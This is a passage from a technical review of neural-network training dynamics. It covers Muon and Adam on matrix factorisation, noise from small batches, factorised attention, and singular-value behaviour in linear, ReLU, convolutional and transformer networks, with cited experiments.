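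Sabanayagam and Lucey point out that Muon nevertheless shrinks a mode whose target is zero to zero in finite time, whereas gradient flow shrinks it only gradually. At depth 2, a mode that starts at 0.01 is gone by time 0.1 under Muon, while gradient flow takes until time 450 to shrink it to a tenth of its initial size. So a network trained with Muon can lose small modes it started with, provided the loss gives them a target of zero.

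### Alignment and balance

All of this assumes that the layers share singular vectors with each other and with the target. Rhee, Simon and Karkada (2026), in *Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics*, studied how two factors reach that state from small random weights. They support their account with calculations in simple cases and with experiments, but say they have not rigorously proved it.

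The vectors align at a rate that depends on the width of the hidden layer. If the layer is wider than the target, the two factors have to align with each other, and their misalignment falls as $(t/\alpha)^{-4}$, where $\alpha$ is the larger of the initialisation scale and the learning rate. If the layer is narrower than the target, it has to converge to the target's largest modes. The misalignment then falls as $(t/\alpha)^{-2(1-1/\rho)}$, where $\rho$ is the ratio of the smallest target mode that fits in the layer to the largest that does not. With $\rho=2$ it falls as $\alpha/t$, and with $\rho$ close to 1 it hardly falls. Experiments with $128\times128$ targets and hidden widths of 32 and 512 matched these rates. Muon therefore still favours large modes when the layer is narrow, because the layer cannot fit the others.

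Rhee and colleagues found that the singular values grow uniformly after alignment, as the formula predicts. On a $32\times32$ target with singular values $10,\,5,\,3.3,\dots$, all the factors' singular values rose together, without the plateaus of gradient descent. The fixed step length also keeps training from diverging at any learning rate, but the singular values keep jumping back and forth across their targets until the learning rate shrinks. Halving the rate at every step is enough for convergence once the weights are close.

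Muon also conserves a different quantity. Instead of the imbalance, which gradient flow conserves throughout training, Muon's flow conserves

$$\sqrt{W_2^\top W_2}-\sqrt{W_1W_1^\top},$$

and only after the factors have aligned. For two positive scalars, this is $a-b$ instead of $a^2-b^2$. Suppose $a=1$, $b=0.1$ and the target is 4. Muon ends at $a=2.5$ and $b=1.6$, and gradient flow at about 2.13 and 1.88. The imbalance $a^2-b^2$ stays at 0.99 under gradient flow but grows to 3.69 under Muon. From a small start the difference $a-b$ is small as well, so both methods end close to balance.

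Rhee and colleagues measured the final imbalance for three shapes of problem and three versions of Muon. In eight of the nine combinations, including every case with ten Newton–Schulz repetitions, the imbalance shrank steadily with the initialisation scale. The exception was the $50\times20$ target with noisy gradients, where the imbalance stayed large however small the initialisation, although the product still fitted the target. Rhee and colleagues suspect that the gradients of the two factors, which have different shapes, contain different proportions of noise, so one factor grows faster than the other.

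They also used the theory to design a learning-rate schedule for a $25\times25$ target. The factors start as tiny multiples of random rotations. The first step, equal in size to the initial weights, aligns the factors with each other, and a second, very large step aligns their product with the target. Halving the learning rate after that led to rapid convergence within a 16-step run.

### Rare classes and unequal singular values

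Flattening helps when a small singular value matters as much as a large one. In a linear classifier, for example, a rare class contributes little to the correlation between inputs and labels, so its singular value can be small. If that value is 100 times smaller than a common class's, a two-layer network under gradient flow takes about 100 times longer to learn the rare class than the common one. Under Muon, the network learns the rare class in a tenth of the time it takes to learn the common one. Dragutinović and colleagues cite experiments by Vasudeva and colleagues on image classes of different sizes, in which Muon learned common and rare classes more evenly than gradient descent. They also cite Shuche Wang and colleagues, who found that Muon beat Adam at memorising biographical facts that appeared with different frequencies.

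*Preconditioning Benefits of Spectral Orthogonalization in Muon* (2026) proves that, for matrix factorisation, the number of steps simplified Muon needs does not depend on $\kappa$, the ratio of the target's largest to its smallest nonzero singular value, and grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy. The step length must shrink geometrically, which agrees with the analysis of Rhee and colleagues.

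In practice the benefit varies with the problem. Parviz, Mishne and Cloninger (2026), in *Reassessing Muon for Matrix Factorization*, compared Muon, with momentum and five Newton–Schulz repetitions, against AdamW and plain gradient descent. They tried at least 20 learning rates for each method on each problem and averaged over three random starts. These are some of the final losses:

| Problem | Muon | AdamW | Gradient descent |
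|---|---|---|---|
| Full target, $\kappa=1$ | $2\times10^{-8}$ | $2\times10^{-13}$ | $2\times10^{-13}$ |
| Full target, $\kappa=125$ | $4\times10^{-7}$ | $1\times10^{-9}$ | $1\times10^{-9}$ |
| Full target, $\kappa=625$ | $9\times10^{-5}$ | $3\times10^{-7}$ | $0.13$ |
| 20% of entries, $\kappa=625$ | $0.010$ | $0.020$ | $0.034$ |
| Non-negative factors, rank 10 | $2\times10^{-9}$ | $0.006$ | $0.48$ |

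Gradient descent failed on the full target only at the widest spread, where Muon did much better but AdamW did better still. The results do not contradict the theorem, because Parviz and colleagues lowered the learning rate only when progress stalled, which probably left Muon's steps too long for an exact fit. Muon had its clearest advantage when all entries of both factors had to be non-negative. Parviz and colleagues suggest that Muon's updates keep the factors from duplicating one another.

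Results on small transformers were also mixed. In *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon*, Beneventano, Abdelmoneum and Poggio (2026) report that Muon beat AdamW on a language model but lost to it on an image classifier.

### What equal speeds can cost

Learning strong features first can help a network if those are the features that generalise. Dragutinović and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, by adding one bright pixel to each training image. The pixel's position depended on the digit, so both the pixel and the handwriting predicted the label. They trained a small convolutional network for 10 epochs with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or full Muon, and tuned the learning rate for each.

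When the pixel and the handwriting in a test image indicated different digits, the network trained with SGD mostly predicted the handwritten digit, while the network trained with Muon mostly predicted the digit indicated by the pixel. Training for 100 epochs gave no sign that the SGD network would eventually switch to the pixel. A linear classifier could read either feature from the last hidden layer of both networks, so both had learned the two features but differed in how much they relied on each.

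The result depends on the pixel's brightness. When Dragutinović and colleagues made it brighter, SGD lost its advantage and Muon became the better choice, since the pixel was now the strong feature that SGD learned first. The same reversal occurred when only 90% or 95% of the training images had the pixel. So neither optimiser is safer against misleading features in general.

Their second test used a linear network, so the theory of products applies more directly. The network had seven input domains and seven output domains, each with its own layer, joined by a shared $64\times64$ hidden layer. Each domain encoded the numbers 1 to 4 in its own way, and the task was to map each number to a fixed output vector. Training covered 14 of the 49 pairs of domains, two for each input domain, and both optimisers fitted those 14 perfectly. The network trained with SGD also gave the right output for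 the other 35 pairs, and its hidden layer had a rank of about 4, which is all the task requires. The network trained with simplified Muon did poorly on those 35 pairs, and its hidden layer had a much higher effective rank.

A hidden mode that serves all the domains receives gradient from every training pair, so under gradient descent it grows faster than a mode that serves a single pair. Muon grows both at the same speed, so the shared solution no longer has an advantage. This is the clearest evidence that gradient descent's bias towards large modes can improve generalisation, although the task was built so that only a shared solution generalises.

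Attention layers, which transformers use to combine information from different positions in a sequence, also contain products of weights. Dragutinović and colleagues analysed a simplified linear attention layer in which each head multiplies a key, a query and a value weight. From a small, aligned initialisation, gradient flow learns one head at a time. Under simplified Muon, each of the three weights grows as $t$ and their product as $t^3$, so all heads learn together. In a simulation with 20 heads and a task that needed only two, gradient descent used two heads and Muon used all 20.

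To see whether this matters in a real transformer, the researchers trained a model with two attention layers on sequences that step around a cycle of eight numbers. The training sequences used steps of 1, 2, 3, $-1$ and $-3$, and the test sequences used a step of $-2$. The model trained with SGD predicted the unseen step almost as well as a step of 2, but the model trained with Muon did not. More weight decay did not help Muon, and Adam and AdamW also failed. But SGD's success disappeared when the researchers used cross-entropy loss, normalised the layers, added the usual feed-forward layers or reduced the rank of the heads. Since standard language models use the first three of these, the experiment provides little evidence about them.

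### Adam and sign descent

Without its running averages and the small constant $\varepsilon$ in its denominator, Adam becomes *sign descent*, which moves every weight by the same amount. When all the layers are diagonal, the entries of the gradient are its singular values up to sign, so sign descent and simplified Muon take identical steps. In this setting, Adam should also learn the modes together.

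The constant $\varepsilon$ can bring back the slow start. Sabanayagam and Lucey show that once a layer's gradient is much smaller than $\varepsilon$, simplified Adam behaves like gradient descent with a larger learning rate. At depth 8, with every layer at 0.01, the layer gradient is $10^{-14}$ times the slope, far below the usual $\varepsilon$ of $10^{-8}$.

No comparable formula exists for layers that are not diagonal, because Adam's steps depend on the coordinates and can rotate the singular vectors. Experiments still suggest the same conclusion. *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow*, a 2026 paper on deep diagonal networks, reports that gradient descent with a small learning rate took much longer to leave a start near zero. It also reports that Adam moved further from the initial saddle than SGD did when fine-tuning an image classifier.

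### Small batches bring the order back

The derivations above use the exact gradient over all the data. In practice, each step uses a random batch, and Muon responds to the noise differently from gradient descent. *From Parallel to Sequential* (Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) showed that this noise can restore one-at-a-time learning.

The mechanism appears even with a single number, where Muon takes the sign of the slope. Without noise, slopes of 0.2 and 0.1 therefore produce steps of equal size. If Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added to each slope before Muon takes the sign, the direction of each step is mostly random, but the average steps are about 0.16 and 0.08. The steeper slope then produces twice the movement on average, as it does in gradient descent. The average step is nearly proportional to the slope whenever the slope is small compared with the noise. Noise with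 mean zero doesn't change the average step of gradient descent.

For balanced, aligned layers and uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, Jacobs and Burkholz derived the average motion under strong noise. They assumed noise of equal strength in all directions, with a variance proportional to the loss. Up to a rescaling of time, the result is

$$\frac{d\sigma}{dt}=\sigma^{1-\frac1N}(s-\sigma).$$

The noise restores the slope $s-\sigma$ but not the missing power of $\sigma$. At depth 2, modes with targets 2 and 1 that start near zero reach half their targets at times of about 1.25 and 1.76, respectively. The mode with the larger target now gets there first, but the two rise together, without the long delays of gradient flow. Greater depth separates them further, and in the limit of infinite depth the equation matches that of a two-layer network under gradient flow.

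Noise also changes the final solution. Jacobs and Burkholz proved that, for diagonal layers and a start near zero, the average motion leads to the exact fit with the smallest sum of $|w_i|^{1+1/N}$. In the example with two diagonal weights, this is $(0.89,\,0.22)$ at depth 2 and $(0.94,\,0.12)$ at depth 3, compared with $(0.67,\,0.67)$ without noise. They also trained a depth-20 diagonal network with 100 weights on 40 examples generated by only five nonzero weights. Sign descent fitted the examples but spread the solution over many weights when each step used all the data, whereas it recovered the five correct weights when each step used one example. At depth 2 the recovery was only partial, as the formula predicts.

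In an experiment with full matrices, a two-layer network learned a rank-5 target from 2,000 examples. The five modes rose together when each Muon step used all the examples, and one after another when each step used a single example. The separation was sharper than the formula predicts, possibly because the noise from real batches is concentrated in a few directions.

The effect of momentum, which practical Muon always uses, is less clear. Rhee and colleagues also found that noise holds back small modes. With batches of four random measurements and no momentum, the eight smallest of 32 singular values in one factor ended at an average of 0.05, compared with 0.61 without noise. Adding momentum raised the average to 0.70 and restored the uniform growth. Jacobs and Burkholz, however, report that the modes appeared one at a time even with momentum. Both findings could be correct, because momentum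 averages over recent batches, which reduces the noise without removing it. The experiments also differed in batch size and started from weights of very different sizes. Noise also does not guarantee a shared solution. Dragutinović and colleagues trained the seven-domain network on random batches, and it still failed on unseen pairs.

For larger models, Jacobs and Burkholz compared the effective rank of the weights after training with Muon at different batch sizes. In an image classifier trained on ImageNet, effective rank rose with batch size, increasing by about 42% from the smallest batch to the largest for the product of the query and key matrices. In a language model with 162 million parameters, quadrupling the batch size raised the total effective rank by only 0.6% at a fixed learning rate, and by 0.3% when the learning rate grew with the batch. These differences are in the direction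 the theory predicts, but final ranks do not show the order in which a network learned its modes.

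## Matrix products inside nonlinear networks

Most networks apply a nonlinear function, such as ReLU, between layers. Layers separated by a nonlinearity do not combine into one end-to-end matrix, so the depth-2 formula does not apply to them. The formula does apply to two matrices with nothing between them, because they multiply to a single matrix, even if the rest of the network is nonlinear.

### Two adjacent matrices

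Suppose a nonlinear network contains two matrices in direct succession. Let $W=W_2W_1$ be their product and $G$ the gradient of the network's loss with respect to $W$. The gradient changes as the other layers train, but the derivation of the end-to-end flow works for any differentiable loss, including one that changes over time. The product therefore follows the depth-2 end-to-end flow if the matrices start balanced, and the imbalance between them stays constant from any start. Both results are exact for gradient flow without weight decay if the loss depends on the two matrices only through their product. A normalisation step between them would violate that condition.

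The equation determines how $W$ responds to a given gradient, but not whether the whole network trains faster, because the other layers respond to the changed $W$ and alter later gradients.

### Split layers in a digit classifier

Arora and colleagues tested this on a tutorial network for the MNIST digits. The network has convolutional layers, which slide small filters over the image, followed by two dense layers. They left the convolutions alone and split the matrix of each dense layer in two:

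- The hidden layer's $3136\times512$ matrix became a $3136\times512$ matrix and a $512\times512$ matrix.
- The output layer's $512\times10$ matrix became a $512\times10$ matrix and a $10\times10$ matrix.

The split added about 250,000 weights to a network of 1.6 million without changing the set of functions it could represent. Under stochastic gradient descent with momentum, the training loss fell considerably faster than in the original network. Arora and colleagues then tried ten base learning rates for each network, from 0.00001 to 0.5, and kept the one that trained fastest. The gap in speed was similar, so a badly chosen learning rate for the original network does not explain it.

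It is less clear that the preconditioner explains this. With the tutorial's initial standard deviation of 0.1, the eigenvalues of $W_1W_1^\top$ in the hidden layer average about 31 and those of $W_2^\top W_2$ about 5, so the two factors start far from balanced. Splitting also changes the initial scale, since the product's entries have a standard deviation of about 0.23 in the hidden layer and 0.03 in the output layer, compared with 0.1 for the original matrices.

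Arora and colleagues also varied the initial standard deviation of the split layers between 0.001 and 0.1, and the speed of convergence hardly changed. At 0.001 the imbalance is only about 0.003, so the balanced formula becomes accurate once the layers have grown. The speed-up therefore doesn't require a large imbalance or a large starting product. But the experiment did not include the control used in the gas-sensor study, where a single matrix was trained with the formula itself. It measured training loss per iteration on one small network. Arora and colleagues expected depth to help in some nonlinear settings but not others.

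### Layers that exist only during training

Adjacent linear layers can be multiplied into one after training, so the extra layers add no computation when the network is in use. Several methods for convolutional networks rely on this. *DO-Conv* (2020) factorises the whole convolution kernel and folds the factors back into one kernel after training. It notes that ExpandNets, an earlier method that expands the kernel across its input and output channels, had shown an advantage only on compact networks, which perform far below mainstream ones.

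*Boosting Pruned Networks with Linear Over-parameterization* (2022) applies the idea to pruned networks. It expands the remaining layers, fine-tunes them and contracts them again. For dense layers, it uses only two or three factors to limit computation. During fine-tuning, it also trains the network to preserve the similarities between examples in each batch, so a gain in accuracy could not be attributed to the factorisation alone.

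RepVGG, another such design, adds parallel branches instead of successive layers. During training, each block sums a $3\times3$ convolution, a $1\times1$ convolution and a copy of its input, and afterwards the three merge into one $3\times3$ convolution. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Re-parameterizing Your Optimizers rather than Architectures*, asked whether the optimiser could reproduce the effect without the extra branches. For two branches of the same shape with constant scales, write

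$$W=\alpha_AA+\alpha_BB .$$

The gradient for $A$ is $\alpha_AG$ and the gradient for $B$ is $\alpha_BG$, so one step of gradient descent changes $W$ by exactly $-\eta(\alpha_A^2+\alpha_B^2)G$. With scales 2 and 1, the multiplier is 5. There is no $\eta^2$ term because a sum, unlike a product, is linear in its parts taken together. The multiplier does not depend on $W$, so parallel branches do not amplify updates along directions where $W$ has large singular values.

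Branches with different kernel sizes give different multipliers at different positions, which together form a fixed diagonal preconditioner. If both convolutions have a scale of 1, the multiplier is 1 at the outer positions of the $3\times3$ kernel and 2 at the centre. It is 3 for the central weights that connect a channel to itself, because the copied input also contributes there.

Ding and colleagues found suitable scales by training them on a small dataset, then trained a plain network with the resulting multipliers. It performed as well as or better than recent, more elaborate designs and trained about 1.8 times as fast as RepVGG. They proved the equivalence for constant scales, so the proof does not cover RepVGG's batch normalisation or consecutive trainable layers. If a branch's scale is trainable, the branch is a trainable number times a trainable matrix, and its multiplier again depends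 on the weights. To reproduce the effect of a product, an optimiser would have to recompute the preconditioner from $W$ at every step.

### The query–key product in attention

Transformers contain a two-factor product by design. An attention head compares two positions in a sequence, with input vectors $x$ and $x'$, by computing the score $x^\top W_K^\top W_Qx'$. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights that add up to one. The key matrix $W_K$ and the query matrix $W_Q$ affect the score only through $W_K^\top W_Q$, and they are balanced when $W_KW_K^\top=W_QW_Q^\top$. Many language models rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so their scores do not depend on the two matrices through this product alone.

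The value and output matrices form a second pair, which determines what the head does with the positions it has selected. Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models*, applied the balanced depth-2 formula to both pairs. They conclude that factorised training closely resembles training a single matrix with a learning rate that rises over time. No learning rate reproduces the preference for large singular values, however, so this conclusion covers only part of the effect.

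To compare the two ways of training, they built a one-layer model in which each pair was either factorised or merged into a single matrix. The task was to predict the next token in a sequence that belonged to one of four classes. Each class had ten informative tokens of its own, and all classes shared ten uninformative ones. All four versions of the model predicted accurately. With a merged output–value matrix, most attention went to the informative tokens, but with both pairs factorised, the model made many correct predictions while paying little attention to those tokens.

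Vashisht and Ramaswamy attribute this to how fast the output–value pair learns. They trained only that pair, holding the share of attention on informative tokens fixed. The factorised pair brought the loss close to zero with a share of 0.2, so sharper attention could reduce it little further. The merged matrix learned more slowly, so sharper attention kept reducing the loss over a wider range of shares. The main comparison used the same learning rates for all versions, and raising the query–key rate removed much of the difference between them. The relative learning speed of the two pairs therefore seems to matter more here than the preference for large singular values.

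Vashisht and Ramaswamy trained models with factorised attention on real data using AdamW, changing only the query–key learning rate. The last column gives the percentage of examples in which a large share of attention fell on task-relevant tokens.

| Task | Query–key rate multiplied by | Test score | Concentrated attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering (SQuAD) | 20 | 56.11 → 56.86 | 12.65 → 42.95 |
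| Hate-speech detection (HateXplain) | 30 | 55.74 → 56.90 | 0 → 43.5 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 100 | 92.43 → 93.41 | 41.67 → 76.85 |

These results confirm that faster query–key learning sharpens attention at similar accuracy. The experiments do not include a comparison between training the factors and training a merged matrix, so they do not test the depth-induced preconditioner in a language model.

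### Linear attention learns in stages

Removing the softmax gives *linear attention*, which is still a nonlinear function of the sequence but is simple enough to analyse. In *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained it on regression problems. Each sequence contains input-output pairs $(x, y)$ that follow a new random linear rule, and the model has to predict the output for one last input $x_q$.

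When the key and query matrices are merged, each head contributes $v\,\beta^\top Ux_q$ to the prediction, where $v$ is a single value weight, $U$ is the merged matrix and $\beta$ is the average of $yx$ over the sequence. Zhang and colleagues showed that this model is equivalent to a two-layer linear network with one output, whose inputs are the products of each entry of $\beta$ with each entry of $x_q$. With one output there is only one mode to learn, so when training starts from small weights, the loss stays on a plateau and then drops once.

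With separate keys and queries of rank one, a head contributes $v\,\beta^\top k\,q^\top x_q$, which has three trainable factors, $v$, $k$ and $q$. The loss now drops once for each eigenvector of the input covariance, starting with the one with the largest eigenvalue. With at least as many heads as input dimensions, the two models can represent the same functions, so the difference in their training comes from the parametrisation.

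The escape times for matrix completion explain the order. If a head's $k$ and $q$ already point along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$, and all three factors have the same small size $a$, the equations of Zhang and colleagues reduce to $da/dt=\lambda^2a^2$, in units of their time constant. A head with starting size $a_0$ therefore escapes from zero at about $1/(\lambda^2a_0)$, which is the depth-3 formula with a slope of $\lambda^2$. For eigenvalues 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and a starting size of 0.01, the times are 625, about 1,110, 2,500 and 10,000. In a simulation with these eigenvalues and four heads, the loss fell in four drops.

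In practice, attention heads have keys and queries of higher rank, and several key–query pairs share one value weight. The shared weight grows with the first pair, so the next pair starts with one factor already large, which shortens some of the plateaus. Dragutinović and colleagues found that all the heads learn together under simplified Muon.

Zhang and colleagues proved where the plateaus lie. They derived the path between plateaus by assuming a particular form for the weights, and simulations matched the result. For softmax attention they have only experiments, which showed the same contrast between one drop and several.

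The starting weights can simplify the motion further. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) shows that if the query and key matrices in linear attention start as the same small multiple of the identity, training changes only their singular values, not their singular directions. The two matrices also stay equal and therefore balanced.

### Low rank in theory and in trained attention

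Factorised attention also shares the low-rank bias of matrix factorisation in some settings. *Implicit Regularization of Gradient Flow on One-Layer Softmax Attention* (2024) derives a bias for separately trained key and query matrices that resembles the known bias of two-factor products and differs from that of a single merged matrix. *Spin glass model of in-context learning* (2024) compares separate and merged matrices experimentally in linear attention. Separate matrices generalised better when training data were scarce, and both versions reached a similar solution when data were plentiful, a pattern also seen in matrix completion.

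*From Condensation to Rank Collapse* (2025) proves a low-rank result for an early stage of transformer training. The paper treats all other weights as fixed while the query and key matrices are still tiny, which makes the equations for these two matrices linear. Each mode then grows exponentially. For example, if two modes start equal, with balanced factors and constant slopes of 2 and 1, one is about 150 times as large as the other in each factor after 5 units of time. The matrices therefore approach low rank relative to their overall size. The theorem concerns the long-time limit of these linear equations, which no longer hold once attention is strong enough to change the slopes.

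*Multi-Head Attention* (2020) reports, however, that in trained models the query–key products of individual heads do not have low rank, while the product of the concatenated query and key matrices does. That product is the sum of the individual heads' products, so its low rank reflects directions that the heads share, whereas the two-factor theory concerns each head separately.

A low stable rank can also be misleading. *Q-First* (2026) measures this quantity, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of them. For the query and key matrices of one language model, it was about 48 out of a possible 1,024. But cutting both matrices down to rank 48 raised the model's prediction error by 1.92 bits per byte of text, and even cutting them to rank 512 raised it by 0.15 bits. A matrix with one singular value of 10 and 999 of size 2 has a stable rank of about 41, although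 most of its squared size is in the small modes. A preference for large modes can produce such a spectrum even if removing the small modes would still increase the error.

### What survives a ReLU

When a ReLU separates two layers, each input activates some hidden units and switches off the others. For an input $x$, the network computes $W_2DW_1x$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. $D$ depends on the input, so $W_2W_1$ does not describe the network.

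Part of the conservation law remains. Let $a_i$ be the incoming weights of hidden unit $i$, which form a row of $W_1$, and let $b_i$ be its outgoing weights, which form a column of $W_2$. The unit contributes $b_i\max(0,\,a_i^\top x)$ to the output. Multiplying $a_i$ by a positive number and dividing $b_i$ by the same number changes nothing, so gradient flow conserves

$$\lVert b_i\rVert^2-\lVert a_i\rVert^2\quad\text{for every hidden unit } i .$$

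These are the diagonal entries of the imbalance matrix. The off-diagonal entries can change, because mixing two units before a ReLU generally changes the function. With 100 hidden units, a linear network conserves 5,050 numbers, compared with 100 for a ReLU network. Achour and colleagues cite a proof by Marcotte and colleagues that two-layer ReLU networks have no other conserved quantities.

Equal norms are not enough to align the layers. Take

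$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Every unit has incoming and outgoing weight vectors of length 1, so the conserved numbers are all zero. But $W_1$ has singular values $\sqrt2$ and 0, while both singular values of $W_2$ are 1. The balanced formula requires matching singular values, so it fails even for inputs that activate both units. This may be one reason depth had a weaker effect in the ReLU networks that Watanabe and colleagues trained on power-law tasks.

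### Convolutional layers and the geometry of the flow

Convolutional networks have fewer ways to divide a function among their layers, which restores part of the theory. A stack of linear convolutions is equivalent to one convolution with a larger filter, and gradient flow conserves the difference between the squared norms of neighbouring filters. Predicting how the larger filter changes also requires knowing which smaller filters produced it.

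Achour and colleagues answer this question by treating the filters as polynomials, whose product corresponds to the larger filter. If a one-dimensional filter moves one position at a time, the answer can be ambiguous:

$$(1,6,11,6)=(1,1)*(1,5,6)=(1,2)*(1,4,3)=(1,3)*(1,3,2),$$

where $*$ denotes the combination of two filters. If we rescale each pair to equal norms, the eigenvalues of the preconditioner add up to about 55.7, 57.0 and 59.2. The same function with the same conserved quantity can therefore respond differently to the same gradient.

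This ambiguity disappears if every one-dimensional filter except possibly the last moves more than one position at a time. It also disappears for signals with two or more dimensions, such as images, if each layer's filter is wider than one entry in at least two dimensions. Achour and colleagues proved that in both cases almost every end-to-end filter has only one factorisation, up to the scale of each layer and sometimes the order of the layers. The conserved differences fix the scales up to sign, so the end-to-end filter and the starting differences determine the preconditioner, even if the layers start out of balance. In a fully connected linear network, only a balanced start guarantees this.

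The argument extends to a two-layer convolutional network with a ReLU between the layers. Unless the network is zero, some region of inputs makes every first-layer output positive. The network is linear within this region, so the factorisation result identifies its filters up to scale. The conserved difference then determines their sizes, and the ReLU rules out a change of sign. Apart from the exceptional one-dimensional cases, the function therefore determines the weights and how the function changes under a gradient step.

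Fully connected ReLU networks do not have this property. Achour and colleagues give two sets of layers that agree on all positive inputs and have the same conserved quantities but respond differently to the same gradient. With a ReLU, their positive result covers only two layers, and it has no equivalent of the speed law for singular values.

### Singular values in practical networks

Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, looked for the behaviour of linear networks in larger models. The main experiments followed the singular values of every weight matrix in four networks:

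- VGG-16, a convolutional network, classified small colour images.
- A UNet generated images of digits.
- An LSTM, a network that processes sequences step by step, recognised speech.
- A transformer modelled text from Wikipedia.

In all four, the largest singular values grew disproportionately fast. The effective rank, which Yunis measured as an entropy divided by the number of singular values, generally fell during training. Removing the smaller half of the singular values from every matrix except the last left the loss close to that of the full network, but removing the larger half did not.

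The pattern agrees in direction with the speed law. In a balanced linear network of depth $N$, a layer's singular value $s$ changes at a rate of $s^{N-1}$ times the slope along its mode, so large values move faster when the slopes are equal. But curves of singular values over time cannot show whether the slopes were equal. Even under gradient flow on a single unfactorised matrix, a mode with target 2 initially grows twice as fast as one with target 1. A direct test would divide each singular value's speed by the matching component of the gradient.

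Yunis tested the assumption of balance by measuring how well the singular vectors of neighbouring layers matched. Balance would require the layers to be aligned at the start, but they were not. A weak alignment among the largest modes appeared early in training and then mostly faded. The derivation of the speed law therefore does not apply to these networks as a whole, even though their singular values behave similarly. The transformer's query and key matrices, the pair with no nonlinearity between them, did align with each other. This fits the two-factor theory but does not confirm it, because the transformer was trained with AdamW, whose steps do not obey the conservation law.

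Weight decay is another explanation for the falling rank. Stronger decay lowered the effective rank in all four networks, and the strongest setting also aligned neighbouring layers of the transformer. Decay can reduce rank without factorisation, because it shrinks every mode that the gradient does not sustain. In two small networks that memorised their training data long before they generalised, the effective rank fell at the same time as the validation loss. These networks did not develop a low-rank solution without weight decay, although rank and validation loss still fell together in a run with 90% of the data and no decay.

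The labels also matter. Yunis trained a fully connected network on images with either true or random labels, and it fitted both sets of labels perfectly. With true labels, the middle layers had a lower effective rank and stayed aligned despite the nonlinearities between them, even without weight decay. With random labels, alignment appeared and then disappeared. Both networks had the same depth, so depth alone cannot explain the difference.
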